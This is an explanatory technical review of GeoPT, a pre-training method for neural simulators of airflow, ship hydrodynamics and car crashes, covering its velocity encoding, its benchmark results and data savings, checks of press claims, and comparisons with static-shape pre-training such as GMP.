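The simulation determines the direction of the velocity but not its size. Pre-training measures speed in units per step, where every object is five units long and a step has no fixed duration in seconds. In principle, the right size depends on the object's length, the fluid's viscosity and the real speed, but Wu and colleagues found that a rough choice was good enough. They recommend a size between 0.1 and 1.0 for slow cases, such as cars and ships moving at less than 100 metres per second, and between 1.0 and 2.0 for fast ones.

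Take a ship that meets the water at a yaw angle of 8 degrees, meaning that it points 8 degrees away from its direction of travel. With a size of 0.3, the velocity at every point in the water is

0.3 × (cos 8°, sin 8°, 0) ≈ (0.297, 0.042, 0)

At a yaw angle of −8 degrees, the second number, the sideways component, becomes −0.042 and the rest of the velocity stays the same. The yaw angles in the team's simulations range from −10 to 10 degrees, so this component stays between −0.052 and 0.052. The network can distinguish yaw angles only by these small differences.

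The team used a step of 0.3 units for cars, ships and crashes, although this implies very different time scales. A 200-metre ship at 12 metres per second covers 12 metres in a step, which takes one second. A five-metre car at 140 kilometres an hour covers 30 centimetres, which takes 8 milliseconds.

For aircraft, whose speed varies between simulations, the team scaled the real speeds to 1.0 to 1.4 for the NASA-CRM airliner and 1.4 to 1.8 for the much faster AirCraft designs. Li and Xiao imitated these two benchmarks with speeds of Mach 0.5 to 0.9 and Mach 2 to 7, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound. If those are the benchmarks' own ranges and the scaling is linear, an airliner at Mach 0.72 would have a scaled speed of 1.22. An airliner at Mach 0.9 and an AirCraft design at Mach 2 would both have a scaled speed of 1.4. This is not a problem if each task has its own fine-tuned network, but one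 network for both tasks would need a common scale.

A size of 0.3 is also unusual in pre-training. Only (0.3/2)³, or about 0.3 percent, of the random velocities are 0.3 or smaller, while the two aircraft ranges cover 22 and 39 percent. The full dataset still contains about 170 million of these slow paths, but the network has trained on far more paths at speeds that suit aircraft than at speeds that suit cars.

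### Wrong directions and other speeds

To test how much direction matters, Wu and colleagues rotated all of a task's velocities by the same angle, up to 40 degrees, and fine-tuned the network with them. The rotated velocities distinguish one simulation from another as well as the correct ones do, but the error still rose as the angle grew.

Wu and colleagues point out that a network trained from scratch can use any consistent encoding of the conditions, since it learns what the encoding means from the simulations. The pre-trained network has already learned what a velocity means, so a wrong direction activates the wrong associations between points. The test supports this explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if the same rotations were also applied to a network trained from scratch.

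The error rose more for the two aircraft tasks than for the slower ones, which GeoPT attributes to the aircraft's higher speeds. Turning a velocity vector of length 0.3 by 40 degrees moves its tip by 0.2 units, while the same turn moves the tip of a vector of length 1.6 by 1.1 units.

The team also varied the speed, trying values below 1.0 for the slow tasks and from 0.2 to 2.6 for aircraft. The slow tasks generally did better with small values and the fast ones with larger values, and the recommended ranges are based on these results. For a time-dependent version of the ship task, however, the team divided the usual speed by five, to 0.06, which is outside the recommended range for slow tasks.

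Both tests used the base model, all the training simulations and the full 200 epochs. A poor choice of speed could matter more with 20 simulations than with 100, because the network would have less data to correct for it. Someone with a new kind of task would probably have to fine-tune the model separately at several speeds and compare the results on simulations set aside from training.

### Independent particles and a uniform wind

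In pre-training, neighbouring particles have unrelated velocities, whereas in a car simulation all the points have the same velocity. Any one particle could have that velocity in pre-training, but it is practically impossible for all of them to have it at once. Random velocities almost cancel out over a cloud of 36,864 particles, so their average is typically about 0.005 in each direction. In fine-tuning, the average is 0.3 for cars and up to 1.8 for aircraft.

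This mismatch may do little harm. A particle's arrows depend only on its own velocity, so a network that learned the pre-training task perfectly would also predict the right arrows when all the particles fly the same way. Fine-tuning can then adjust the weights to the uniform wind. But a real wind creates a pattern across the whole car, with a sheltered region behind it, and the network isn't trained on a common direction of flow until fine-tuning.

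Li and Xiao's own method, SimpFlow, avoids the mismatch. Each of its pre-training examples has one flow direction for all points, chosen to resemble the later tasks. For cars, the air always comes from straight ahead, and for ships the yaw angle stays within 10 degrees. SimpFlow did better than Li and Xiao's version of GeoPT in most of their flow tests, but it also learns to predict approximate air velocities and pressures instead of distances, so the shared direction may not be the reason. A shared direction is also not enough by itself. Li and Xiao pre-trained another network with the same directions on flow fields from a simple geometric rule, and it did worse than a network trained from scratch on the surface pressure of DrivAerML cars.

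A more direct test would be to pre-train GeoPT with one random velocity per cloud and compare it with the original. Wu and colleagues' published experiments vary the shapes, the number of motions, the number of steps and the type of distance, but not whether particles share a velocity. Sharing would also have a disadvantage, because with 100 motions per shape the network would train on at most 100 different velocities around each car, instead of the 3.7 million that independent particles provide.

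### Several properties in one number

Some simulations have more settings than a velocity's direction and size can represent separately. How a car body crumples depends on the metal's stiffness, which determines how far it bends under a given load, and its strength, which determines when it gives way. GeoPT has only one speed per point to represent both. If a user added scores for stiffness and strength, a stiff, weak panel could have the same speed as a flexible, strong one, and the network could not distinguish them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information as a limitation.

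GeoPT's crash benchmark hardly tests whether the model can account for different materials. All the simulations use the same car and differ only in the angle of impact, so each part is always made of the same material. The network can learn how a part behaves from its position, without any input for the material. Position alone would not be enough for a manufacturer comparing steel and aluminium doors on the same car.

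As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose additional inputs whose weights start at zero, as in ControlNet, a method for adding new kinds of input to image generators. Suppose that a is the list of 11 numbers that the network already receives for each point, and m is a list of material properties. The first layer would then compute

A a + B m

where A contains the pre-trained weights and B the new ones. Because B is zero at the start, the material has no effect at first and the network behaves exactly as it did after pre-training. Training then changes B wherever the material helps to reduce the error. The proposal is part of the team's future work, so its effect on accuracy is still unknown.

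Other neural simulators commonly take the settings as separate inputs. In *Geometry Meets Physics*, for example, the networks for crashes receive six numbers that describe the simulation.

### What a user needs

Given a new car, the pre-trained GeoPT network predicts distances to its surface. To obtain pressures, a user must first fine-tune the network on labelled simulations of similar cars. The team used about 100 simulations for each task. Once fine-tuned, the network fits the description in MIT News, in which users "simply upload 3D models" and specify the direction and speed of a force, and GeoPT returns a kind of heat map of the effects on the object.

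The user also has to decide how to express the settings as velocities and then run the fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' runs last 200 epochs, with one simulation per training step and a step size that rises to 0.001 and then falls. On one A100, a run takes about 3 hours for the base model, 6 for the large and 10 for the huge. Generating the labelled simulations takes far more computing, about six million core-hours for 100 at DrivAerML's level of detail, though a user may already have suitable ones from earlier designs.

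*Geometry Meets Physics* starts more cautiously, by training only the new first and last layers while the rest of the network stays fixed. The new layers produce random numbers at first, and the large corrections this causes could otherwise damage what the network learned in pre-training. GeoPT needs this precaution less because it keeps its first layer.

A fine-tuned network handles new designs and conditions similar to those in its training simulations. A different kind of problem requires new simulations and another round of fine-tuning. MIT News gives the example of predicting whether a boat stays afloat over turbulent waves, but the team's ship simulations start with flat water and provide only the average pressure and flow over the last 20 seconds, so fine-tuning on them gives a network no data on whether a boat would sink. Scientific Computing World wrote that the approach could work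 on a broader range of systems "without requiring extensive retraining". This is reasonable if it refers to a few hours of fine-tuning on a GPU, but it leaves out the new simulations that each different kind of problem requires.

On their project page, Wu and colleagues describe setting the velocity condition as a way to "prompt" the pre-trained model. GeoPT still needs new training for each task, whereas a language model can be prompted to take on a new task with written instructions alone. Wu draws a similar distinction in his talk slides between BERT, an older language model that needed fine-tuning for every task, and GPT, which needs only a prompt and perhaps a few examples. He adds GeoPT to the comparison with a question mark and states that it "is NOT a physics foundation model".

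Most of what a user needs to repeat the fine-tuning is public. Wu and colleagues write on the page for the pre-trained networks that their GitHub repository contains setup instructions and fine-tuning scripts for tasks that include cars, aircraft and ships. The simulations for AirCraft, ships and crashes are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence and take up about 17 gigabytes, according to the dataset page, which also links to DrivAerML and NASA-CRM. NASA-CRM adds only about 3 gigabytes, so anyone with a suitable GPU can fine-tune GeoPT on four of the five tasks without running a solver or downloading terabytes of data.

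Repeating the pre-training is harder. *Geometry Meets Physics* noted in October 2026 that the repository lacks the complete code for it, and so rebuilt the procedure from the description in the GeoPT paper. Any differences between its GeoPT results and the original ones may be partly due to details that the description doesn't specify.

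## Results on cars, aircraft, ships and crashes

On all five tasks Wu and colleagues tested, the pre-trained network was more accurate than the same network trained from scratch. With the full set of about 100 training simulations per task, its error was 10 to 20 percent lower. But some of the tasks are narrower than their names suggest, and MIT's article describes two of them wrongly.

### The five benchmarks

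| Benchmark | What varies | What the network predicts | Mesh points | Training / test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML (cars) | Shape | Surface pressure, air velocity | 160 million | 100 / 20 |
| NASA-CRM (airliner) | Control surfaces, speed, angle of attack | Surface pressure | 450,000 | 105 / 44 |
| AirCraft (aircraft designs) | Shape, speed, angle of attack, sideslip | Six aerodynamic quantities | 330,000 | 100 / 50 |
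| DTCHull (ships) | Hull shape, yaw angle | Average pressure and water velocity | 240,000 | 100 / 20 |
| Car-Crash | Angle of impact | Highest stress in each part | 1 million | 100 / 30 |

Engineers at Amazon, Ford, Siemens Energy and two simulation companies created DrivAerML. It is the most demanding of the four flow tasks, with a hybrid solver and 160 million cells. Ashton and colleagues compared their solver's results with wind-tunnel measurements of the original car. The pressures along the top of the body agreed closely, but the region of disturbed air behind the front wheels was narrower in the simulation than in the tunnel. A neural simulator trained on these data can at best reproduce the solver's results, including these differences from the measurements.

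The airliner benchmark comes from *Introduction of Applied Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling Benchmark Cases* (2025), by Bekemeyer, Hariharan and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, the US military and NASA. It uses the Common Research Model, an aircraft that exists only for research. NASA describes it as representative of a widebody commercial transport, with a cruising speed of Mach 0.85. According to Zhou and colleagues, the data consist of 149 RANS simulations at an altitude of 37,000 feet, and the benchmark specifies which 105 are for training. The aircraft is the same in every simulation except for its movable surfaces. *MENO* (2026), which describes a rival neural simulator, lists the six settings that vary: speed, angle of attack, two aileron positions, the elevator and the tailplane.

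AirCraft is much more varied. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the data in the Transolver++ paper, which describes more than 30 designs, each simulated under five flow conditions by aerodynamicists at an aircraft design institution. The Transolver++ and GeoPT papers differ on what the network has to predict. The Transolver++ paper lists the pressure coefficient, density, pressure and three velocity components, whereas the GeoPT paper refers to six forces and moments.

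The GeoPT team made the other two benchmarks itself. For the ships, it generated 130 hulls with a program that varies their curvature and length-to-width ratio, and used a RANS solver to simulate 50 seconds of flow around each. For the crashes, it took a public computer model of a Neon, a small saloon car, and simulated it hitting a rigid obstacle at angles between −45 and 45 degrees. The solver, OpenRadioss, divides the car body into small elements and calculates the stress in each as the body crumples. The network has to predict each element's highest von Mises stress during the crash. Von Mises stress combines pulling, pushing and shearing into one number, which engineers compare with the strength of the material.

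Three of the five benchmarks come from members of the GeoPT team or their close colleagues. GeoPT also improves results on the two from outside groups, DrivAerML and NASA-CRM, so the overall result doesn't depend on the team's own data.

### Accuracy with all the training simulations

The table gives the relative L2 error of the base model after 200 epochs. The last two columns give the standard deviation over five training runs, which measures how much the error varies by chance.

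| Task | From scratch | With GeoPT | Reduction | Deviation, from scratch | Deviation, GeoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 0.093 | 0.075 | 20% | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| NASA-CRM | 0.100 | 0.088 | 12% | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| AirCraft | 0.110 | 0.090 | 18% | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| DTCHull | 0.181 | 0.146 | 20% | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
| Car-Crash | 0.198 | 0.177 | 10% | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

On every task, the improvement is at least 12 times the larger of the two standard deviations, so random variation in training is not a plausible explanation. The choice of simulations may matter more. When the team trained the network from scratch on AirCraft, the error was 0.122 with 60 simulations, 0.138 with 80 and 0.110 with 100. Going from 60 to 80 simulations raised the error by about 15 times the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues report that training on this task was unstable, even with steps a tenth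 of the usual size, and they think this is because the test aircraft look quite different from the training aircraft.

The team repeated the comparison with five amounts of data and four lengths of training on each task, for a total of 100 combinations. GeoPT had a lower error than the network trained from scratch in all 100. After 200 epochs with only 20 simulations, its error was 28 percent lower on cars, 41 percent lower on ships and 29 percent lower on crashes. On AirCraft the errors were nearly equal, at 0.170 for GeoPT and 0.172 from scratch, apparently because 20 simulations of such varied aircraft were too few for either network.

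The crash result is harder to interpret than the others because only the angle varies. Neighbouring angles are 0.9 degrees apart on average when a hundred are chosen at random from a 90-degree range, so most test crashes are within half a degree of a training crash. The paper doesn't include the obvious baseline of copying the stresses from the nearest training crash, or averaging those from the nearest two. If copying gave an error of, say, 0.15, neither network would be of much use here. But copying could also do much worse, because a slightly different angle can change which parts of the car touch first.

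### How many simulations GeoPT saves

The claim that GeoPT needs 20 to 60 percent less data comes from the same experiments. For DrivAerML, the table shows the error of a model trained from scratch after 200 epochs and the error of GeoPT after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs.

| Training cars | From scratch, 200 epochs | GeoPT, 50 | GeoPT, 100 | GeoPT, 150 | GeoPT, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.216 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
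| 40 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.111 |
| 60 | 0.112 | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 80 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.075 |

A model trained from scratch on all 100 cars has an error of 0.093. GeoPT has an error of 0.111 with 40 cars and 0.091 with 60 (last column), so it can match the model trained from scratch with 40 percent fewer cars. With all 100 cars, GeoPT's error falls below 0.093 after 100 epochs instead of 200 (bottom row), which is twice as fast.

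The same procedure gives these figures for all five tasks:

| Task | Error to match | Simulations needed | Saving | Epochs needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 0.093 | 60 of 100 | 40% | 100 of 200 | 2 |
| NASA-CRM | 0.100 | 84 of 105 | 20% | 100 of 200 | 2 |
| AirCraft | 0.110 | 60 of 100 | 40% | 150 of 200 | 1.3 |
| DTCHull | 0.181 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 50 of 200 | 4 |
| Car-Crash | 0.198 | 60 of 100 | 40% | 100 of 200 | 2 |

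Because the team tried only five amounts of data, the savings come in steps of 20 percentage points. Drawing straight lines between the measured errors gives savings of about 42, 26, 45, 61 and 43 percent, so the rounding does not overstate GeoPT's savings. With 40 ships, GeoPT's error is 0.180, compared with 0.181 for the network trained from scratch on 100, and on crashes the two errors are equal to three decimals after 100 epochs. Wu and colleagues write that 95 percent confidence intervals support all the data savings, with a margin of 0.001. GeoPT with less data is therefore about as good as the network trained from scratch on all of it, but not necessarily better.

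Needing far fewer simulations also doesn't always mean a large improvement in accuracy. On ships, the network trained from scratch had almost stopped improving: its error was 0.190 with 60 hulls and 0.181 with 100. Accepting an error of 0.190 would therefore reduce the number of simulations needed by 40 percent without any pre-training. On the airliner, the error of the network trained from scratch was still falling fast, from 0.137 with 63 simulations to 0.100 with 105, so the same gain in accuracy replaces fewer simulations.

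Wu and colleagues have another explanation for the small saving on the airliner. They argue that GeoPT helps most when shapes vary a lot, since it has trained on thousands of them, and the airliner's shape hardly changes. The reductions in error fit this fairly well, as they are smallest for the airliner and for the crashes, where the shape before impact never changes. But GeoPT still saves 40 percent of the data on the crashes, as much as on the 3D shapes of DrivAerML. The steepness of the learning curve probably explains at least part of the difference.

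### What the savings are worth

For DrivAerML, 40 fewer simulations save

40 × 61,440 core-hours ≈ 2.5 million core-hours

The 40 runs would take 67 days on the 1,536 cores that Ashton and colleagues used for a typical run, which is about 400 times the computing used to generate the synthetic data. If a high-fidelity simulation costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, the 40 runs would cost at least $40,000 and perhaps several hundred thousand. The 144 GPU-hours of pre-training cost a few hundred dollars at typical rental prices. For a task like this one, pre-training saves more than it costs even if only one firm uses the network.

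The calculation assumes that the firm has not yet run the 100 simulations and accepts an error of 0.093. A firm that already has all 100 saves nothing on them, but gets an error of 0.075 instead of 0.093. Training from scratch would probably take at least 40 more cars to reach 0.075, judging by how slowly the error falls between 80 and 100 cars. On the other flow tasks, the meshes have a few hundred thousand points instead of 160 million, so each simulation that GeoPT saves is worth much less.

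The faster training matters little by comparison. Fine-tuning the base model takes about three GPU-hours, so halving this saves about 1.5 GPU-hours. Pre-training takes 144 GPU-hours, so a user would have to fine-tune the network about 96 times to save that much.

### Comparison with other neural simulators

All these figures compare GeoPT with the same Transolver network trained from scratch under the same conditions. This measures the effect of pre-training, but it doesn't show how GeoPT ranks among neural simulators, so Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model under the settings of two earlier papers.

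One of these, *Geometry Aware Operator Transformer as an Efficient and Accurate Neural Surrogate* (2025), introduced a rival network called GAOT. In the comparison with GAOT, the networks train on 450 DrivAerML cars and predict only surface pressure. GeoPT's mean squared error was 0.0034, compared with 0.0042 for Transolver trained from scratch. The square root of this error, which is easier to compare with the relative L2 error, is 11 percent lower for GeoPT. Pre-training still helps with more than four times as many cars, though by less than the 20 percent measured with 100 cars on the full task. This result is more encouraging than the independent test with 128 cars, in which a rebuilt GeoPT made Transolver++ less accurate.

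On the airliner, again with 105 simulations, GeoPT lowered the average absolute error by 10 percent but the root mean squared error by only 2 percent. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so GeoPT seems to improve predictions at typical points on the aircraft more than at the worst ones. Both GeoPT and the team's own Transolver were far more accurate than GAOT on these two benchmarks, so most of GeoPT's lead over GAOT comes from the network and its training, not from the pre-training.

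The other earlier paper is the one on Transolver++, which used 140 AirCraft simulations for training and 10 for testing. Here GeoPT had an error of 0.062, slightly below the 0.064 of Transolver++ and well below the 0.083 of Transolver trained from scratch. Wu and colleagues call this state of the art. But Zhou and colleagues, who posted their paper in the same month, report 0.058 for Transolver-3 without any pre-training. (This assumes that all these papers predict the same AirCraft quantities, which their descriptions leave in doubt.)

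NASA-CRM allows a cleaner comparison because the benchmark fixes the training and test cases. The errors in surface pressure are:

| Neural simulator | Pre-training | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Transolver (Wu and colleagues) | No | 0.100 |
| Transolver (Zhou and colleagues) | No | 0.096 |
| GeoPT, base model | Yes | 0.088 |
| Transolver-3 | No | 0.087 |
| MENO | No | 0.067 |

The two teams' results for Transolver are close, although Zhou and colleagues used three times as many layers and trained for longer. Pre-training improved Transolver about as much as the redesign in Transolver-3 did. *MENO*, from September 2026, performs much better than both. Pre-training might improve these newer networks too, but nobody appears to have tried it.

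The errors reported for DrivAerML in different papers are hardly comparable. Zhou and colleagues trained Transolver on 400 cars and report errors of 0.048 for surface pressure and 0.068 for air velocity. *RETO* (2026), which introduces another rival network, gives 0.116 and 0.121 for Transolver on the same dataset. The difference between these results is several times larger than the effect of GeoPT, so a fair test has to train both networks the same way.

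### Checking MIT's description

MIT News reports that GeoPT trains on "up to 60 percent less data compared to leading models" and reaches peak performance twice as fast. Both claims match the paper if the 60 percent is read as the saving on one of the five tasks, and peak performance as the best result of the network trained from scratch. GeoPT usually takes the full 200 epochs to reach its own best result. Wu and colleagues also use "up to 60%" in their ICML summary.

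For ships, MIT News reports that GeoPT needs 60 percent less training data and trains four times faster. Both figures are correct, but they come from different runs. With 40 hulls and 50 epochs, GeoPT's error was 0.196, above the target of 0.181. With 60 hulls and 50 epochs, it was 0.164, so a user could meet the target with 40 percent less data and training that is four times faster.

The crash data contain a single car, and Wu and colleagues list the angle of impact on their project page as the only thing that varies. The network predicts the highest stress in each element, not the shape of the wreck. The article is therefore wrong to say that GeoPT simulated "how different types of cars look after colliding with another object" and correctly predicted how they would deform. The stress predictions are also far from precise, with an average error of 18 percent, although they may be good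 enough to show which parts of the body take the most load.

The ship benchmark uses time-averaged results, so it doesn't cover the article's example of a boat staying afloat either. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that predicts the flow at the next moment from the current flow, and pre-training lowered its error from 0.062 to 0.054. This version is closer to a simulation of moving water, but it still concerns the waves a ship makes on initially flat water, not a ship in a storm.

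MIT News also mentions fighter jets. This must refer to AirCraft, since NASA-CRM is an airliner, but neither paper names the AirCraft designs. The example illustrated in the GeoPT paper flies at Mach 7, more than twice the top speed of any fighter in service. AirCraft also had the smallest gain in training speed, a factor of 1.3.

### 100 million mesh points in seconds

In the same article, Wu states that GeoPT made simulations "with over 100 million mesh points in seconds". Only DrivAerML has meshes of this size. The GeoPT paper gives no prediction times, but Zhou and colleagues timed two similar networks on the same cars. On one A100, Transolver-3 took 260 seconds per car and AB-UPT took 220.

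GeoPT's base model has 8 layers, while Transolver-3 has 24. If the time depended only on the number of layers, GeoPT would need about 90 seconds. But it uses the older, slower form of the Transolver calculation and has to process many points repeatedly. The network processes each of the 400 subsets of the air around the car together with a subset of about 440,000 surface points, which adds up to about 336 million points for a mesh of 160 million. To finish within a minute, it would have to process each subset in 0.15 seconds.

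A minute or several minutes on one GPU therefore seems more likely than a few seconds. The subsets are independent, so a user with dozens of GPUs could process them in parallel and get the result in seconds. Predicting only the surface pressure would also be much faster, since it involves only about 9 million points. In any case, the solver takes over 500 times as long as Transolver-3, and it uses 1,536 cores rather than a single GPU.

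### Drag and lift

The relative L2 error measures how well a network predicts a field, but a car designer often wants a single number, such as the drag. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from the total force on the surface:

F = ∫ [ −(p − p_∞) n + τ ] dS

C_d = F · d / (½ ρ v² A)

Here p is the pressure at a point on the surface, p_∞ the pressure of the undisturbed air, n an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface, and τ the friction force per unit of area. The integral adds up the pressure and friction forces over the whole surface. The second line gives the drag coefficient C_d, where d is the direction of the oncoming air, ρ and v are the air's density and speed, and A is the car's frontal area. The lift coefficient uses the upward direction instead of d.

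On DrivAerML, GeoPT predicts the pressure and the air velocity but not the friction τ, so its output is enough to calculate only the drag from pressure. Most of a car's drag comes from low pressure at the rear, but on many ships friction along the hull dominates. A user who wanted a ship's total resistance would have to add friction to the predicted quantities and fine-tune the network again.

A model with a lower field error can still predict a coefficient less accurately. Luo and colleagues report both errors for AirCraft in the Transolver++ paper. A network called GNO had a higher field error than Transolver (0.129 compared with 0.092) but a lower error in the lift coefficient (0.031 compared with 0.037). Field errors affect the lift most when they have the same sign everywhere, because they then do not cancel.

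Designers also need to know which of two similar cars has less drag. To assess this, Zhou and colleagues use R², the share of the variation between cars that the predictions account for. On DrivAerML, AB-UPT reaches an R² of 0.963 for drag, with a field error of 0.038 for surface pressure. Its typical drag error is still about a fifth of the typical difference between a car and the average (√(1 − 0.963) ≈ 0.19). GeoPT's field error with 100 training cars is about twice as large as AB-UPT's, though it also covers air velocity. Wu and colleagues do not report drag or R² for GeoPT, so its 20 percent lower field error could improve the ranking of designs a lot or hardly at all.

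## Does the gain come from the motion or from the shapes?

GeoPT's pre-training combines thousands of 3D shapes with the motion of particles around them, and either could explain its success. Wu and colleagues credit the motion, writing on their project page that "geometry-only supervision is meaningless for physics". But in the autumn of 2026, two other teams made networks clearly more accurate by pre-training them on static shapes. The GeoPT team's experiments show that one static task, predicting the direction and distance to the nearest surface point, is poor preparation, but other static tasks work much better.

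### The GeoPT team's tests without motion

For their comparison, Wu and colleagues pre-trained Transolver on the static arrow alone, with the loss

L_shape = E[ ‖F(x; G) − h_G(x)‖² ]

This is GeoPT's loss without the velocities or the two later arrows. Another experiment adds knowledge about shapes without pre-training Transolver itself, using Hunyuan3D, a model from Tencent that generates 3D objects. Its encoder compresses a shape into 3,072 tokens of 64 numbers each, from which Hunyuan3D can rebuild the shape in detail. An extra attention layer passes these tokens to Transolver. The table gives the relative L2 error after 200 epochs on all the training simulations.

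| Task | From scratch | Shape-only pre-training | Hunyuan3D features | GeoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 0.093 | 0.202 | 0.094 | 0.075 |
| NASA-CRM | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.088 |
| AirCraft | 0.110 | 0.199 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| DTCHull | 0.181 | 0.190 | 0.211 | 0.146 |
| Car-Crash | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.193 | 0.177 |

On DrivAerML, shape-only pre-training more than doubled the error. The pre-trained network, when trained on 100 cars, was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 20. The Hunyuan3D features helped only on crashes. Feeding features from a pre-trained GeoPT into a new network did help, but less than pre-training the network itself.

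The results count against Wu and colleagues' explanation that shape-only pre-training fails because it leaves out conditions such as the wind. It did the most harm on DrivAerML, where the wind never changes and the shape alone determines the field. It did no harm on the airliner, whose speed and angle of attack vary while its shape hardly does. If missing conditions were the main problem, it should have done more harm on the airliner than on DrivAerML.

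The team's pictures of Transolver's tokens suggest a better explanation. After training on solver data, the network assigns the air in front of the car and the air behind it to different tokens, and treats the left and right sides alike. After shape-only training, it assigns front and back to the same token and treats the two sides differently. Shape-only training uses the arrow to the nearest surface point, which doesn't depend on the direction of flow, so the network doesn't have to distinguish upstream from downstream. However, the evidence is pictures of a few tokens, not a measurement over many cars.

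Wu and colleagues also argue formally that shape-only pre-training loses information because it learns only an average of what GeoPT learns. But the loss comes from leaving out the two later arrows, not from averaging. Averaging a perfect GeoPT's first arrow over all velocities does give the shape-only answer, but that arrow is the same for every velocity, so averaging it loses nothing.

### Cases where static shapes helped

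Shape-only pre-training helped in some cases. With 20 crash simulations, it cut the error from 0.364 to 0.294. GeoPT cut it to 0.260, so shape-only pre-training achieved about two thirds of GeoPT's improvement. With 40 or more simulations, shape-only pre-training was worse than training from scratch.

The team tested 100 combinations of task, amount of data and length of fine-tuning, and shape-only pre-training beat training from scratch in 26 of them. Most of the 26 were short runs, and 23 were on the airliner or the crashes. None were on DrivAerML or AirCraft. On crashes, the shape-only network was ahead with every amount of data after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, but only with 20 simulations after 200 epochs. Some of what the network learned from static shapes evidently helped early in fine-tuning but hurt its accuracy later.

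Random starting weights contain no knowledge of cars, so pre-training that was merely useless should raise the error only slightly. An error twice as high suggests that the static task left the weights in a state that 200 epochs of fine-tuning could not correct.

The network's inputs may be part of the reason. GeoPT's input format includes each point's distance and direction to the surface, so a network with these inputs can solve the shape-only task by multiplying them, one point at a time, without learning how the parts of a car relate to each other. Wu and colleagues write that their shape-only network predicts the arrow from positions, which may mean that it did not receive the distance and direction. In that case, it could not solve the task by multiplication alone, but it had to learn to use those inputs from scratch during fine-tuning. Either way, the shape-only version had a disadvantage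 that has little to do with physics.

### How many steps, and which distance

GeoPT tested pre-training with different numbers of moves (τ). In the static case, with no moves (τ = 0), pre-training brought no benefit. One move was enough for a large improvement. GeoPT uses two because they gave the best balance across the tasks, while three or four were better on only some of them.

Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of further gains to discretisation error, which builds up when a program approximates a curved path by short straight steps. That explanation is strange because the particles fly straight. The distance they travel may be a more likely cause. A particle covers 1.5 units per step on average, so after four steps a typical particle that hits nothing is six units from its start, which is more than the object's length. Its arrow is then long and carries little detail about the shape,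 yet long arrows tend to dominate a squared error.

The signed distance, the team's weaker alternative to the arrow, is positive outside an object and negative inside. GeoPT uses no positions inside objects, so the sign never changes and the target is reduced to three distances per particle. Without motion, the signed distance performed so much worse than the arrow that the team used the arrow for its main shape-only comparison.

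### Fewer shapes or fewer motions

In a further experiment, the team cut the pre-training data to 6 or 25 percent of its full size, either by using fewer shapes with all 100 motions each or by using all the shapes with fewer motions each. At 6 percent, both versions have about 81,000 examples, made from 808 shapes with 100 motions each or from 13,463 shapes with 6 motions each. The table shows how much of GeoPT's improvement over training from scratch remained.

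| Task | 6% of shapes | 25% of shapes | 6% of motions | 25% of motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 60% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| NASA-CRM | 23% | 81% | 72% | 91% |
| AirCraft | 1% | 54% | 4% | 75% |
| DTCHull | 23% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| Car-Crash | 87% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

For cars, ships and the airliner, cutting the number of shapes reduced the gain far more than cutting the number of motions. On AirCraft, cutting either to 6 percent removed almost the entire gain. Wu and colleagues think AirCraft needs many motions because speed, angle of attack and sideslip all vary there. That may be right, but speed and angle of attack also vary on the airliner, which kept 72 percent of its gain with six motions per shape.

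Even with six motions per shape, the network can train on nearly 200,000 different paths around each shape, because every motion gives 32,768 particles their own velocities. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding more motions, and motion itself could still be essential.

The comparison may also be unfair to the runs with few shapes. An epoch covers each shape once, so 200 epochs with 808 shapes amount to 162,000 clouds of particles, compared with 2.7 million in the full run and in the runs with fewer motions. Wu and colleagues don't mention adding epochs to make up for this. If they added none, the network with the fewest shapes trained on 6 percent as many clouds as the full run.

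Two other tests favour variety. Pre-training on cars alone for the car tasks, on aircraft alone for the aircraft tasks and on boats alone for the ship task was worse than the mixture on every task except AirCraft. The smaller, corrected version of ShapeNet was also worse on most tasks than the first version, despite the faulty surfaces and misaligned models in the first. (The same doubt about the length of training applies to these runs.)

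### A static method from Munich and Stuttgart

In October 2026, *Geometry Meets Physics* challenged the GeoPT team's conclusion directly. Its method, GMP, uses no motion and not even realistic objects, only random assemblies of simple solids. A program samples 1,024 points on the surface of each assembly and 2,048 around it. For each surface point, the network predicts the normal, an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to the surface, and the curvature, which is zero where the surface is flat. For the points around the object it predicts the same vector distance as GeoPT's first arrow. The loss is a weighted sum:

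L_GMP = w_n L_n + w_c L_c + w_h L_h

where L_n, L_c and L_h are the errors in the normals, the curvature and the vector distance. A change in the weights that improves one prediction can make another worse, so the researchers use an algorithm called ConFIG, which looks for a change that improves all three at once.

The next table adds GMP to the comparison of the rebuilt GeoPT with training from scratch on Transolver++. The numbers are relative L2 errors. SHIFT-Wing contains variants of the NASA research airliner, and SHIFT-Crash contains car crashes.

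| Task | Simulations | From scratch | GeoPT, rebuilt | GMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 16 | 0.685 | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| | 32 | 0.559 | 0.443 | 0.453 |
| | 64 | 0.329 | 0.309 | 0.302 |
| | 128 | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.178 |
| SHIFT-Wing | 16 | 0.603 | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| | 32 | 0.403 | 0.266 | 0.265 |
| | 64 | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| | 128 | 0.209 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| SHIFT-Crash | 16 | 0.611 | 0.488 | 0.530 |
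| | 32 | 0.601 | 0.428 | 0.563 |
| | 64 | 0.548 | 0.410 | 0.356 |
| | 128 | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.322 |

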